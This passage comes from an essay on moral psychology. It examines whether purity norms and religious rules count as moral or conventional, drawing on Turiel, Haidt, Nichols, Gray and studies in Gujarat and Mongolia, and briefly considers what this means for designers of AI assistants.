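Incest was different because, as the first section described, a substantial number of students thought it was wrong everywhere but seldom mentioned harm. Turiel and colleagues acknowledged that of all the disputed issues, incest came closest to their moral domain. They still did not call these judgments moral, mainly because they thought it more precise to reserve that word for the standard cases and because they wanted their terms to distinguish the components of a judgment, including assumptions about reality.

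This decision keeps the students' answers from counting against the link between morality and harm, but it creates a problem for the second premise, which treats every rule that is not about harm, justice or rights as a convention. Even if a judgment about incest is not moral because it does not cite harm, it does not follow that the rule against incest is a convention. The students thought the rule was neither local nor changeable, so the rule as they understood it fails the tests for a convention as well as the harm-and-rights criterion.

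The incest findings are weaker evidence that people moralize acts they consider harmless. The researchers inferred students' views about harm from the reasons the students gave, instead of asking them whether anyone was hurt. Someone who says that incest is unnatural may also believe that it damages families without mentioning it. Haidt did ask adults whether a brother and sister who kiss in secret hurt anyone, and most said that they did.

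Haidt later used a stronger version of this story, in which two siblings have loving, consensual sex and use contraception. Interviewers asked people why it was wrong and rejected each harm they suggested. If someone worried about deformed children, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. People eventually ran out of reasons, which Haidt called "moral dumbfounding." He concluded that their judgment had come from intuition and that they had talked about harm to justify it afterward. Gray and colleagues cite later work that casts doubt on this conclusion, because people still see harm in the siblings' behavior. People may not believe an interviewer who says that nobody is hurt, and they may sense a harm they can't name.

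### Disgusting table manners

In 2002, the philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed that strong feeling sets moral rules apart. On his theory, children learn many rules from the people around them and treat some as more than conventions because breaking them arouses strong emotion. Harm usually arouses such emotion, since most people find suffering upsetting. But disgust is a strong emotion too, so Nichols predicted that people would also treat rules against disgusting behavior as more than conventions.

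Nichols tested this on stories about ordinary moral violations, breaches of convention and disgusting behavior. In one, Bill spits in his water at a dinner party before drinking it. Nichols then asked whether this would be OK if the hosts had said that anyone could spit in their food or drink. People's judgments of the disgusting acts resembled their judgments of the moral violations, not of the breaches of convention. They explained their judgments of the disgusting acts by citing disgust rather than harm.

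In a second experiment, Nichols also gave people a questionnaire that measures how easily they are disgusted. High scorers considered the disgusting acts more serious than low scorers did, and were less likely to say that the host's permission would make the acts all right.

If Nichols was right, even American college students can treat a rule as independent of authority when it isn't about harm. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the students did not extend the rule to other places, so the rule passed only one of Turiel's two tests.

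Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron replied in 2009 that Nichols had never asked people whether Bill's behavior affected anyone. When they repeated the experiment with this question included, 71 percent said that his behavior negatively affected the other guests. These participants were more likely to say that Bill should not spit even if the host allowed it. Royzman and colleagues then gave people the disgust questionnaire two weeks before the stories, so that thinking about Bill could not influence their answers. This time, how much harm people saw in the act, but not how sensitive they were to disgust, predicted whether they thought it would still be wrong without a rule against it or in a country that accepted it.

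The 2009 results are a serious problem for Nichols's theory and a reason to be wary of any study that labels an act harmless without asking participants. They are less of a problem for Haidt. Bill spits in front of other people who are trying to eat, while the man in Haidt's story is alone with his chicken. Haidt also asked about harm, and many of the poorer adults who saw none still condemned the acts as wrong everywhere. So people probably moralize disgusting manners because of their effects on others, but the 2009 results don't show why people moralize disgusting things done in private.

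### Reflection and social class

In 2014, Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin proposed another explanation for Haidt's results. They started from Turiel's distinction between acts that are harmful in themselves, such as torturing a puppy, and acts that do harm only because a community has a certain rule, such as wearing pajamas to school.

To see this difference, a person has to imagine the rule gone and ask whether the harm is gone too. Royzman and colleagues suspected that some people fail the moral/conventional task because they do not take this step. They gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

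People with lower scores were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would not be OK even in a culture whose members had all agreed that it was. Royzman and colleagues inferred that some apparently moral judgments about harmless acts are mistakes in hypothetical reasoning. Because other research had linked poverty to worse cognitive performance, they also suggested that the class differences Haidt found came from the "cognitive limitations" of his poorer participants and not from different values.

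They did not collect the data needed to test this explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they could have given the reflection test to richer and poorer people and checked whether the scores accounted for the gap. Links between reflection and moral judgment and between poverty and cognitive performance do not establish that reflection explains why poorer people in Recife or Philadelphia condemned eating the dog.

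Haidt's own figures also count against Royzman's view. Only 17 percent of the adults in his study said that ignoring a school's uniform rule would be bad everywhere. Half of the adults were poor, so even if everyone who gave this answer was poor, they would make up about a third of the poorer adults. At least two-thirds of the poorer adults could therefore imagine a place without the rule and see that not wearing a uniform there would be fine. Yet the poorer adults condemned the offensive acts as bad everywhere about 66 percent of the time. Royzman might answer that it is harder to set aside a rule that one feels strongly about. But then the strength of the feeling would explain much of the difference, as Nichols thought.

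The explanation is more plausible for the poorer children in Recife, most of whom treated even rules about uniforms and table manners as binding in every country. They may have been unable to imagine the rules not existing. Or they may have understood the question and believed the rules hold everywhere, as Shweder would expect of people who see the social order as a moral order.

### The theory that moral judgment follows perceived harm

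The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein have turned Turiel's reply into a general theory of moral judgment, the theory of dyadic morality. It defines harm as damage that an intentional agent causes to a vulnerable "patient", and the agent and patient together form the dyad. According to the theory, the more clearly an act seems to fit this pattern, the more immoral people should find it. An act must also violate a norm and arouse negative feeling for people to condemn it morally.

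The agent who causes harm might be a person, a company or a god, and the patient who suffers it might be a child, a nation, the environment or a soul. The singer Anita Bryant, who campaigned against gay rights in the United States in the 1970s, thought these rights would lead children into homosexuality, destroy their souls, undermine the family and eventually cause anarchy. A supporter and an opponent of gay rights could be using the same idea of harm even if the supporter sees no victims and the opponent sees millions.

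People have long associated purity with danger. Gray and colleagues mention an old account from Samoa of a high priest who could kill trees by glancing at them. In 1888, the doctor John Harvey Kellogg warned that lustful thoughts and unchaste acts destroy the body and ruin the soul. People who hold such beliefs do not see impurity as separate from harm.

Turiel's explanation was about beliefs that people can state, whereas Gray and Schein think that people perceive harm intuitively, often before they reason about it. They also think that seeing harm in an act leads people to condemn it, and that condemning an act leads them to see harm in it.

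The evidence includes a 2015 study by Gray and Jonathan Keeney, which Gray and colleagues cite. People rated how impure and how harmful supposedly harmless acts were, and the two ratings correlated above .86, so they shared at least 74 percent of their variation (the square of the correlation). Gray and colleagues conclude that impurity and harm hardly seem to be distinct.

The correlation is strikingly high, but it does not show why the two go together. Someone who finds an act repellent may rate it badly on every scale. The theory's own claim that condemnation produces perceptions of harm makes the result harder to interpret. If a person first condemns the man with the chicken and then starts to feel that someone must have suffered, the perceived harm is not the reason for the original judgment.

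Haidt and other moral foundations researchers object that the theory defines "harm" so broadly that it covers everything. If a defiled soul, an offended god and a weakened nation all count as victims, it is hard to think of a condemned act without one. Shweder's three ethics would then all be about harm, but only because "harm" would include whatever the ethics of community and divinity were meant to describe. The theory also risks being impossible to refute, because its defenders could identify a victim in any case.

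Gray and Schein have two answers. Their definition of harm has definite parts, and people on both sides of the debate agree on its central examples, such as child abuse. They also argue that psychologists should take seriously the harm that participants say they see, instead of deciding for them that an act is harmless. This second point is persuasive as far as it goes, and Turiel made the same complaint about Shweder. But it applies equally to people who say they see no harm, and Gray and Schein give those denials less weight. They suggest that people see harm automatically and need effort to judge an act harmless, so a person who calmly denies that anyone was hurt may have reasoned away what they first perceived. If neither a report of harm nor a denial of it can count against the theory, the objection has force.

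Perceived harm explains much of the moralizing of purity but not all of it, judging by people who answered both questions. It explains the most in Mongolia, where most of the students who moralized the purity stories saw harm in them, and less in Haidt's three cities, where adults named no victim in most of their answers. The difference may be partly due to the questions, since the Mongolian students were asked about psychological as well as physical harm.

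### At least nine meanings of purity

The question of whether purity norms are about harm may not have a single answer, because psychologists have used "purity" to mean many things. Gray and colleagues found 158 papers published between 1990 and 2019 that defined moral purity, 135 of which also measured it. They sorted the definitions and measures into nine meanings and found that most papers used several.

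| Meaning of purity | Papers | Example from the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding what disgusts | 137 | Whether someone did something disgusting |
| Avoiding germs and contamination | 129 | Eating rotten meat |
| Chastity and sexual taboos | 124 | Sex between an 18-year-old and a 67-year-old |
| Respecting God | 81 | Following religious beliefs |
| Keeping to the natural order | 87 | Whether an act was unnatural |
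| Protecting the soul | 79 | Signing a paper that sells one's soul |
| Self-control | 40 | Whether someone could control their desires |
| Being moral in general | 37 | Not swearing, lying or gossiping |
| Having no immoral thoughts | 24 | Meditating to keep impure thoughts away |

Gray and colleagues count nine meanings of purity, though they accept that others might count more or fewer. The average definition combined between three and four of these meanings. In 116 papers, the definition did not fully match the measure. A researcher might, for example, define purity as care for the soul and then ask people about rotten meat. Gray and colleagues argue that because purity is not one thing, it cannot be a single mental mechanism of the kind moral foundations theory proposes.

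They think the concept is such a mixture because psychologists took up purity as a counterexample to harm-based theories, and so came to understand it by what it is not. About 16 percent of the definitions explicitly described purity violations as wrongs without harm, and another 60 percent implied this by contrasting purity with harm. A category defined as "not harm" can include almost anything, just as the category of animals that are not cats includes worms and woodpeckers.

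Two related studies by Nicholas DiMaggio and others support the claim that purity is unusually mixed. Americans compared the stories that psychologists use for purity, harm and loyalty. On average, they rated the purity stories as less similar to one another (2.27) than the harm stories (2.76) or the loyalty stories (2.89). They also thought the purity stories fitted their definition worse than the other stories fitted theirs, with average ratings of 0.55 for purity, 1.17 for loyalty and 1.91 for harm.

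Critics of moral foundations theory wrote the review and coded the definitions themselves, although they published the full text of each one so that others could check. Their figure of 60 percent depends on a generous rule that counted a definition as implicitly opposed to harm if a paper merely set it beside a definition of harm. Any paper that lists several moral foundations has to do this, so the same rule would often define loyalty as "not harm" too. The 16 percent of definitions explicitly opposed to harm are firmer evidence. So is the finding that nearly half of the measures explicitly described an act as harmless or asked people to assume that it was.

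These results matter for the second premise because a psychologist who defines purity violations as harmless wrongs makes the premise true by definition. Interviews could not then show that a purity norm is about harm, because a norm about harm would not count as a purity norm. It is better to identify purity norms by how people defend them, and then ask whether those people also see harm in breaking them.

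The answer differs from norm to norm. Rules about rotten food or unwashed hands clearly concern harm. So do many rules about protecting the soul, if one believes souls can be damaged. Rules about respecting God are harder to classify, because many believers do not think humans can injure God. They might say that blasphemy withholds what God is owed, which sounds more like injustice than harm. Rules about keeping to the natural order are the hardest to explain in terms of harm, since a person can think an act unnatural without thinking that it hurts or wrongs anyone. The American students who condemned incest as contrary to the biological order may have been an example.

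### Purity rules as protection for self-control

In *Moral Disciplining* (2023), Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard connect many purity rules to harm in another way. They try to explain why people in many societies condemn apparently victimless pleasures, such as casual sex, gluttony, drinking and some kinds of music and dancing, and why they praise fasting, modest dress and regular prayer. They argue that people believe these habits affect self-control, and that cooperation depends on self-control. Staying faithful to a spouse, keeping a promise, doing a fair share of the work and holding back from violence all require resisting temptation. People therefore worry that someone who gives in to small bodily pleasures will later give in to cheating or aggression.

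On this account, purity rules are preventive, like a rule against having an open bottle of whiskey in a car. The bottle itself does not hurt anyone, and a particular driver may never drink from it, but the rule exists because drunk drivers hurt people.

The account fits the widow's fish well. Her neighbors forbid it because they think it will stir her desire and lead her to have sex. The same goes for the onions, garlic and lentils that the Bengali widow gave up. The account also helps explain why people might condemn an act and still say, truthfully, that it hurt nobody. They fear future harm from the kind of person the actor may become.

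The self-control account fits other cases less well. The son's chicken is forbidden because of what it does to his father's soul, not because it might corrupt the son. A rule that bans one kind of meat but allows unlimited amounts of another does little to limit appetite, although keeping any strict diet takes discipline. The account also doesn't easily explain why students in Ulan Bator condemned a man with a stomachache for relieving himself in an empty temple. Self-control appears in only about a quarter of the papers that Gray and colleagues reviewed, so a theory of self-control would at best explain part of what psychologists have called purity.

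The reason a rule exists can also differ from the reason a person follows it. A fast may have spread because it trained people in restraint, which helps prevent harm, even though believers keep it because God commands it. Turiel's task measures what the believer thinks, so the rule's history would not by itself place the rule in the moral domain.

### The dilemma for a designer

A designer who uses the harm-and-rights criterion to sort purity norms faces a dilemma. In the first case, the norm is not about harm, injustice or rights, which seemed true of the rule against incest for some American students. Shweder and Haidt object that the criterion then excludes the norm from morality by definition, without showing that it is a convention, and that the people who hold the norm do not treat it as one, since they think it applies everywhere and no authority can lift it.

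If the norm is about harm, as the widow's neighbors believed, then it is a moral rule by the designer's own criterion. A designer who classifies it as convention because it concerns fish considers only the act and ignores what people think the act does. Turiel, Killen and Helwig accused Shweder of the same error.

The designer can avoid this second problem by counting only real harm and denying that a meal can offend a spirit or prevent a soul from being saved. Many people would agree, but the designer is then rejecting a religious belief, which is more controversial than applying a neutral definition of morality. A company may sound neutral when it says it treats dietary rules as local custom, but if its reason is that breaking them harms nobody, it has taken a position on whether the dead have spirits.

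Some purity norms prevent no harm except upsetting people who are used to the rule, and that harm would disappear along with the rule. Turiel's school would class such a norm as a convention, and a designer could do the same without denying anyone's beliefs about souls. To identify these norms, the designer would have to ask the people who hold them what they think would happen if everyone agreed to give up the rule.

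The widow's neighbors would presumably answer that the fish would still arouse her and would still offend her husband's spirit. A designer who thinks they are wrong has a reason to call their rule mistaken, but not to call it a convention. People can change a convention by agreement, and on the neighbors' view no agreement could change the effects of eating the fish.

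## Rules held to bind only the members of a faith or group

Many religious rules about food, dress and worship fit neither of Turiel's two categories, since his moral rules hold for everyone and his conventions are open to change. Believers think that their leaders cannot lift these rules, as with moral rules, but that the rules apply only to people of their own faith, as with conventions. For example, a Hindu can believe that nobody has the power to make it right for a Hindu widow to eat fish and still see nothing wrong with a Methodist widow eating it.

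### Rules that the clergy cannot lift

Turiel's own school documented this pattern. In *God's Word, Religious Rules*, Nucci and Turiel (1993) interviewed 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16 about four moral and seven nonmoral rules of their religion. They asked whether religious authorities could change each rule, whether it applied to people outside the religion, and whether the act would still be wrong if God had said nothing about it. They then put similar questions to 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children.

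Kunzman (2003), in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, reports that over 90 percent of the children considered moral violations, such as stealing, wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. They did not extend the nonmoral rules to outsiders in this way. Yet many of them denied that religious authorities could change those rules, including a high percentage of the Orthodox Jews and about 60 percent of the Christian fundamentalists, according to Rosas (2012) in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*. By contrast, in an earlier study by Nucci, only 40 percent of Catholic youths thought it would be wrong for the Pope to remove rules about religious or sexual behavior.

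The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Orthodox children's judgments as authority independent but not generalizable. "Authority" here means the clergy, because most of the Orthodox Jews and fundamentalists accepted that God could change the religious rules. About 90 percent of them said it would be wrong even for God to change the moral rules. Rosas takes this as support for Turiel, since the religious rules depend on someone's will. But people can change a convention, and these children thought no human could change their religious rules.

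The question about God is also hard to interpret. Kunzman points out that Jews and Christians usually think of God as perfectly good, so a child who tries to imagine God commanding murder has to imagine a different God. When an interviewer put this to a 17-year-old named Faith, she replied, "That changes the whole thing." Kunzman accepts that the children separated religious rules from moral ones, but he denies that their morality was wholly independent of religion, because many who said that stealing hurts people also cited God's law.

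### Beef and idols in Gujarat

Srinivasan, Kaplan and Dahl (2018), in *Reasoning About the Scope of Religious Norms*, studied the same question in Gujarat, a western Indian state with a history of Hindu-Muslim violence. They interviewed 100 Hindu and Muslim children aged 9 to 15 about Hindu norms, such as the ban on eating beef, and Muslim norms, such as the ban on worshipping idols. For comparison, they also asked about hitting.

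UC Santa Cruz's *Children in India exhibit religious tolerance, study finds* (2018) reports that almost none of the children thought Muslim children should follow Hindu norms, while at least half thought Muslim children should follow Muslim norms. The researchers had thought that children might well apply their own religion's rules to everyone, since most believers think their god is the true one. Most of the Hindu children said that Muslims could eat beef. By contrast, 95 percent of the children said hitting was not okay, and most thought it would be wrong even if religious authorities or a god permitted it.

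A cow suffers as much when a Muslim eats it as when a Hindu does, so a child who objected to beef mainly because it harms the cow should have objected in both cases. Most of the Hindu children didn't, so they must have had some other reason, perhaps a duty that Hindus have to a holy animal.

The children all lived in the same state, so they cannot have been assigning rules by place and were instead assigning them by religion. How strictly they held the rules is less clear, because "at least half" could leave many who did not think even members had to obey. Quartz's *Kids in India might be the future of religious tolerance* adds that Hindu children were more lenient about Hindus breaking Hindu norms than Muslim children were about Muslims breaking Muslim ones. Adults may be less tolerant than these children. Audun Dahl, one of the researchers, notes that adult believers often want other people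 to follow their norms.

Some people think their purity norms bind outsiders too. The Mongolian students who condemned a man for eating his dead dog thought it would be wrong in other countries as well. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) describes a 1987 study of traditional Arab villages in Israel, where children treated mixed-sex bathing much as Turiel's subjects treated hitting. One therefore cannot tell from a norm's subject matter whom its adherents think it binds.

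### Which rules believers call moral

Believers also differ over whether their religious rules are moral rules. In *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021) asked people about this directly. They did not use Turiel's tests, because his critics do not accept that those tests identify morality. Participants rated how far they agreed with a norm, such as that Muslims should eat only halal meat, and then said whether their judgment was a moral judgment or some other kind.

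The researchers recruited about 50 people from each of five groups: Hindus, Jews, Mormons, Muslims and secular Americans. The survey contained 50 norms, ten from each religion. The researchers then used cluster analysis, a statistical method, to group the norms that people had rated similarly.

The secular participants' moral cluster contained eight norms, all about harm, justice or rights. The Jewish participants' moral cluster contained the same eight. They put seven of the ten Jewish norms in a separate group, which suggests they considered these rules special but not moral. Mormons included the same eight and added seven norms of their own religion. Muslims included seven of the eight, along with nine of the ten Muslim norms. The Hindus' answers formed no clear moral cluster. A second round with new participants produced the same main results.

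Levine and colleagues suggest that the difference may partly reflect whether a religion seeks converts, as Mormonism and Islam do and Judaism generally does not. They are cautious about this because the groups also differed in ethnicity, education and much else. Language is a particular concern for the Hindu participants, because only 36 percent were native English speakers and the method depends on how people understand the word "moral."

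The survey had no question about whom each rule binds, so it cannot show whether a Muslim who calls the halal rule moral thinks Christians should follow it. The wording of the norms also varies on this point. One reads that many Muslims believe "they" should eat only halal meat, and another that many Muslims believe "no one" should engage in homosexual acts. A person could sincerely call both rules moral but apply only the second to outsiders.

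### Grave harms in other times and places

Defenders of Turiel's tests can treat religious rules as exceptions. Some philosophers compare moral judgment to a natural kind such as gold, whose typical properties occur together because of what gold is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this view allows for a few cases in which authority independence and generalizability do not occur together. Finding one without the other in rules against hurting people would be a more serious problem.

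Kelly and colleagues suspected that they do, and that earlier researchers had missed this by asking only about the kind of harm that children do in a schoolyard. They surveyed 1,635 adults online, most of them in the United States. Each participant read two versions of a story, which usually differed in whether an authority had forbidden the act. The table gives the percentage who said the act was OK.

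| Act | Authority allows it | Authority forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing soldiers in a mock interrogation | 58 | 9 |
| Hitting at school | 52 | 14 |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44 | 5 |
| Whipping a sailor | 22 | 6 |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15 | 1 |
| Pulling hair at school | 14 | 4 |

Other stories varied the time or place. Many participants accepted the whipping of a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. Few accepted slavery in either of two settings, 11 percent for ancient Greece and Rome and 7 percent for the American South. The story most like a purity case was about people who eat parts of their dead relatives at funerals. Seventy-four percent accepted this in foreign cultures but only 56 percent in Northern California, although the Californians were also following their own ritual. Some people evidently judge the same custom differently depending on where it is practiced.

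Rosas objects that several of the victims had done something wrong themselves, and a person may think the law properly decides how to punish wrongdoers without thinking it could permit harm to the innocent. He also objects that when a teacher has already allowed hitting, "OK" can simply mean "allowed at this school." The gap between hitting and hair pulling, two very similar acts, suggests that participants understood the question in different ways. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009), in *The morality of harm*, repeated the study with changes and took people's explanations into account. They concluded that people treat harm as wrong everywhere, whatever an authority says, when they also see it as unjust or a violation of rights.

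In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) avoided the problem of deserved punishment by using plainly unjust acts, including rape, theft and unprovoked wife beating. They interviewed 237 adults in California, a Ukrainian village and five small-scale societies in South America, Indonesia and the Pacific. People rated each act on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good, then rated it again supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad," that it happened long ago, or that it happened in a distant society. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly if they happened long ago or far away. Approval by an authority clearly softened judgments in four.

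People who judged an act less harshly after the change still seldom called it acceptable. In *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, Piazza and Sousa (2016) reanalysed the same data and found that between 77 and 98 percent of people who had called an act bad still did so after the change, depending on the society and the question. In *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied that they had never predicted complete reversals. Among people who changed their ratings, far more became lenient than severe, by more than eleven to one for distant societies. In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) found the same softening in Seoul and Los Angeles, though average ratings stayed close to the bad end of the scale.

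The two sides mostly describe different features of the same answers. Almost everyone thinks that rape is wrong in a distant country, though some people feel this less strongly. This does little to threaten Turiel's view of unjust harm. The results for spanking and military training are harder to reconcile with his view, even allowing for Rosas's objections. Many people let the law settle whether a teacher may hit a child, but it would be odd to infer that they see it as a matter of etiquette.

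### Common and particular duties

In Hindu thought, a rule can be serious without applying to everyone. *Dharma*, roughly right conduct, includes duties common to all people (*sadharana-dharma*), such as telling the truth, and duties particular to someone's station or circumstances (*vishesha-dharma*). Students, parents, kings and monks each have particular duties that it would be a mistake for the others to take on. The rule in Bhubaneswar that a widow must not eat fish looks like a particular duty, since it applies to her because she is a widow.

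Purity, like avoiding harm, can be seen as a duty for everyone, not only for members of a group. The Laws of Manu, an ancient Sanskrit legal text, lists purity alongside non-injury, truthfulness and not stealing among the duties of all four social classes. A Hindu may therefore think that everyone should be pure, but that what purity requires of people depends on who they are.

Kush Varshney's *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) applies these ideas to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Varshney argues that current alignment continues a colonial pattern by assuming that one morality holds absolutely and by putting Western philosophy at the center. He recommends openness to research materials (including the models), to society, and to forms of knowledge that science has excluded. He starts from Hinduism because of its long tradition of argument about dharma, and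 he outlines a technical design for systems that are less morally absolute.

The idea of particular duties is useful here because it lets a developer keep some rules fixed for all users while recognizing others that apply only to particular people, much as the children in Gujarat did with hitting and eating beef. It doesn't settle who decides what a person's station requires. Particular duties have often been based on caste and sex, and people may reject the duties others assign them, as when the Druze women called their husbands' demands unfair. A system that told every Hindu widow to avoid fish would be supporting her neighbors' view of her duties, which she may not share.

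### Two dinner plans

Jainism is an Indian religion centered on nonviolence. Observant Jains do not eat meat, fish or eggs, and many also avoid vegetables that grow underground, such as potatoes and onions. Suppose a Jain in London and a meat-eater in Gujarat, where many people eat no meat, each ask an AI assistant to plan a dinner. If the assistant adapts to local custom, it suggests roast chicken and potatoes to the Jain and a vegetarian meal to the meat-eater.

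Both plans are wrong. The Jain still follows her rule against meat in London, and the Gujarati never had one. Better data about what people eat in each place would not help, because the assistant would only learn more about the users' neighbors. It needs to know which rules each user follows, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. Guessing from a surname would repeat the error, since some people with Jain names eat chicken. If the Gujarati is Muslim, knowing that this user eats meat is not enough either, because the meat may have to be halal.

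The Jain might well think that killing animals is wrong for everyone but that only Jains need to give up potatoes. The assistant can plan her dinner without knowing whether she thinks this. Her view would matter if she were also cooking for friends of other faiths and asked for a chicken dish for them, or refused to serve one.

### From "not universal" to "merely conventional"

A designer who treats a faith's rules for its own members as local custom probably reasons that moral rules hold for everyone. Jains do not expect everyone to avoid potatoes, so on this view their rule must be a convention rather than a moral rule.

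The last step fails because a rule can apply to only some people without being open to change. Only someone who has made a promise has to keep it, but we do not call promise-keeping a convention for that reason. Hare's requirement that moral rules be universalizable permits such rules, since "anyone who makes a promise should keep it" names no one in particular. A believer could likewise say that anyone who belongs to a certain faith should keep its fasts, wherever they live.

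Turiel's question about other countries can fail to show that a person thinks a rule binds only members of a group, because people in another country usually belong to other groups too. Someone who says the act would be fine there may be thinking of the inhabitants, not of a fellow believer who has moved. Researchers can separate country from group membership by changing only the person in the question. *Working across religions, cultures, settings, and development*, a protocol for interviewing children and parents, does this with Rola, a Druze woman who eats pork, and Christine, who is not Druze.

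Rules that bind only a group's members can be conventions, as a chess club's plainly are, but believers may not see their religious rules that way. A chess club's members can vote to change its rules, while the Orthodox children thought that their religious authorities could not change the rules of their faith. Not all believers think they can escape a religious duty by leaving the faith, either.

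None of this makes the Jain's rule a moral one. The Jewish participants in the survey by Levine and colleagues seem to have regarded their religious rules as a third kind, neither moral rules nor ordinary conventions, and Turiel's school could do the same. But a designer should not take a believer's tolerance of outsiders who don't follow the rule as evidence that it is optional for the believer.

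## Whether widespread moral belief in purity makes purity moral

The argument's third premise is that classifying purity norms as conventions denies what their adherents believe about them. A psychologist could do this in two ways. She could report that people in Bhubaneswar regard the rule about widows and fish as a local custom, which would misrepresent them. Or she could report their view correctly and add that they are mistaken, because the rule is a local custom. Better interviews would correct the misreport, but only moral argument could show whether the second claim is mistaken.

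### Two opposites of "moral"

The American philosopher William Frankena pointed out that "moral" has two opposites, "non-moral" and "immoral". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the first contrast concerns what kind of judgment something is, since a judgment might instead be legal, religious, aesthetic or prudential. The second concerns whether the judgment is correct. Suppose a man believes that marriage between people of different races is wrong in every country, whatever the law permits. His judgment passes both of Turiel's formal tests, so by those tests it is moral as opposed to non-moral, even though it is badly mistaken.

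The descriptive and normative senses of "moral" differ in much the same way, so "purity norms are conventions" can mean two things. In the descriptive sense, it means that the people who keep these norms think of them as local and open to change. The interviews with Mongolian students and Orthodox Jewish children showed that this psychological claim is false for many people. In the normative sense, it means that the norms really are local and open to change, whatever anyone thinks. This is an ethical claim, and a survey of how many people believe that God forbids pork, for example, cannot settle it.

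Turiel sometimes used "convention" in a third way, as a technical label. He wrote in 1983 that his terms need not match the way people generally use "convention" and "morality." A researcher who calls a rule a convention in this sense is saying only that it falls outside the category of harm, justice and rights, which doesn't contradict anything believers think. Readers go wrong when they take the label in its ordinary sense and conclude that believers could drop the rule if they liked.

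The third premise is therefore true unless the classification is only a label. But it supports the charge of parochialism less than it seems to, because denying what people believe is not always a fault. Someone would be right to tell the man in the example that his rule about marriage is a human invention, even though he believes otherwise.

The definition of "moral" does not settle the matter either. From the 1950s on, philosophers proposed many conditions that a rule must meet to count as moral, such as that it override other considerations or that neighbors reproach those who break it. Kurt Baier required moral rules to be "for the good of everyone alike," which resembles the harm-and-rights criterion. According to the encyclopedia, decades of work produced no consensus on any of these conditions. Philosophers also disagreed about their task. Frankena thought they should say how people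 ought to use the concept of morality, while Hare and Gewirth wanted to describe how people do use it. A defender of the harm-and-rights criterion therefore needs a moral argument for it, not just an appeal to what the word means.

### From "people judge this morally" to "this judgment is right"

Writers on both sides have moved from the descriptive sense to the normative one without saying so. The encyclopedia cites a 2001 book by Larry Nucci as an example on Turiel's side.

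On the other side, *Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited*, a philosophical critique of the 1993 study, collects examples of recommendations in Haidt's writing. Haidt and his colleagues often say that they are only describing morality. But Haidt and Graham also wrote that long-standing traditions and institutions "should be given the benefit of the doubt," and in *The Righteous Mind* Haidt called anyone who wants all societies to use one particular moral matrix a kind of fundamentalist. Findings about what people moralize could not establish these recommendations alone.

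The word "parochial" makes it easy to move from the claim that many people consider purity a moral matter to the claim that it is one. In a 2010 chapter that the critique quotes, Haidt and Selin Kesebir define moral parochialism as the belief in a single universal moral domain that happens to contain the values of the secular academics who defined it. They contrast it with moral pluralism, the belief that there are several incompatible but "morally defensible" ways to organize a society. A psychologist who assumes that everyone thinks as her colleagues do is parochial, and evidence from Recife or Ulan Bator can correct her. But a philosopher might know all this evidence and still conclude that only harm, injustice and violated rights make an act wrong. She may be mistaken, but she knows what other people believe. Anyone who calls her parochial is assuming that those beliefs are defensible,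 which is the point in dispute.

Shweder has been more careful, at least on this point. He wrote in *Items & Issues* (2000) that the concept of culture "is not a theory of the 'good'" and that what other peoples desire may not be truly desirable. He thinks one can study a culture's values and still criticize them.

### The case for a wider moral domain

Neither Shweder nor Haidt sets out a formal argument that purity is moral in the normative sense. If their findings are to support that conclusion, the argument would have to go something like this:

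1. Many people judge purity violations to be morally wrong.
2. They do so even when they see no harm, injustice or violated right.
3. If many people make a moral judgment, this is some evidence that it is correct.
4. So there is some evidence that purity violations are wrong in themselves.

The first premise is well supported. *Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited* challenges the second by examining the 1993 interviewers' question about harm, which was whether the act had "hurt" anyone. People often use "hurt" for injury or emotional pain, but harm can also include losses a person never notices, such as damage to a reputation. The comparison story about the swing, in which a boy is physically hurt, may have reinforced the narrower meaning. The word "anyone" also suggests an individual. A Catholic in Recife who thought the man with the chicken had offended God or damaged the community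 could truthfully have said that he hurt nobody.

The critique's other objection is that being bothered by the disgusting acts may be a psychological harm, so people may have condemned the acts because they felt harmed themselves. Averaged across the groups, 73 percent said that seeing the acts would bother them. The study's most important result came only from these people, so the objection threatens it.

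The point about "hurt" is fair, but the interviewers also asked who was hurt and how, so people could have mentioned God or the community, just as some mentioned food poisoning and later guilt. The point about offense is less persuasive, because many university students were bothered too and still accepted the foreign custom. The critique suggests that the students may have absorbed a liberal legal tradition that does not count offense as harm. But if the two groups disagree about whether offense is a harm that can make a private act wrong, they disagree about morality in much the way Haidt claimed. The critique shows that the 1993 study did not rule out every belief about harm, but not that such beliefs explain the results.

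### Kass on repugnance

Even if the first two premises are true, they show nothing about right and wrong without the third. Leon Kass, an American bioethicist, gives a well-known defense of something like the third premise. His *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997) argues against human cloning and appeared soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep. Kass admits that revulsion "is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he adds that this is not always for the better. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words.

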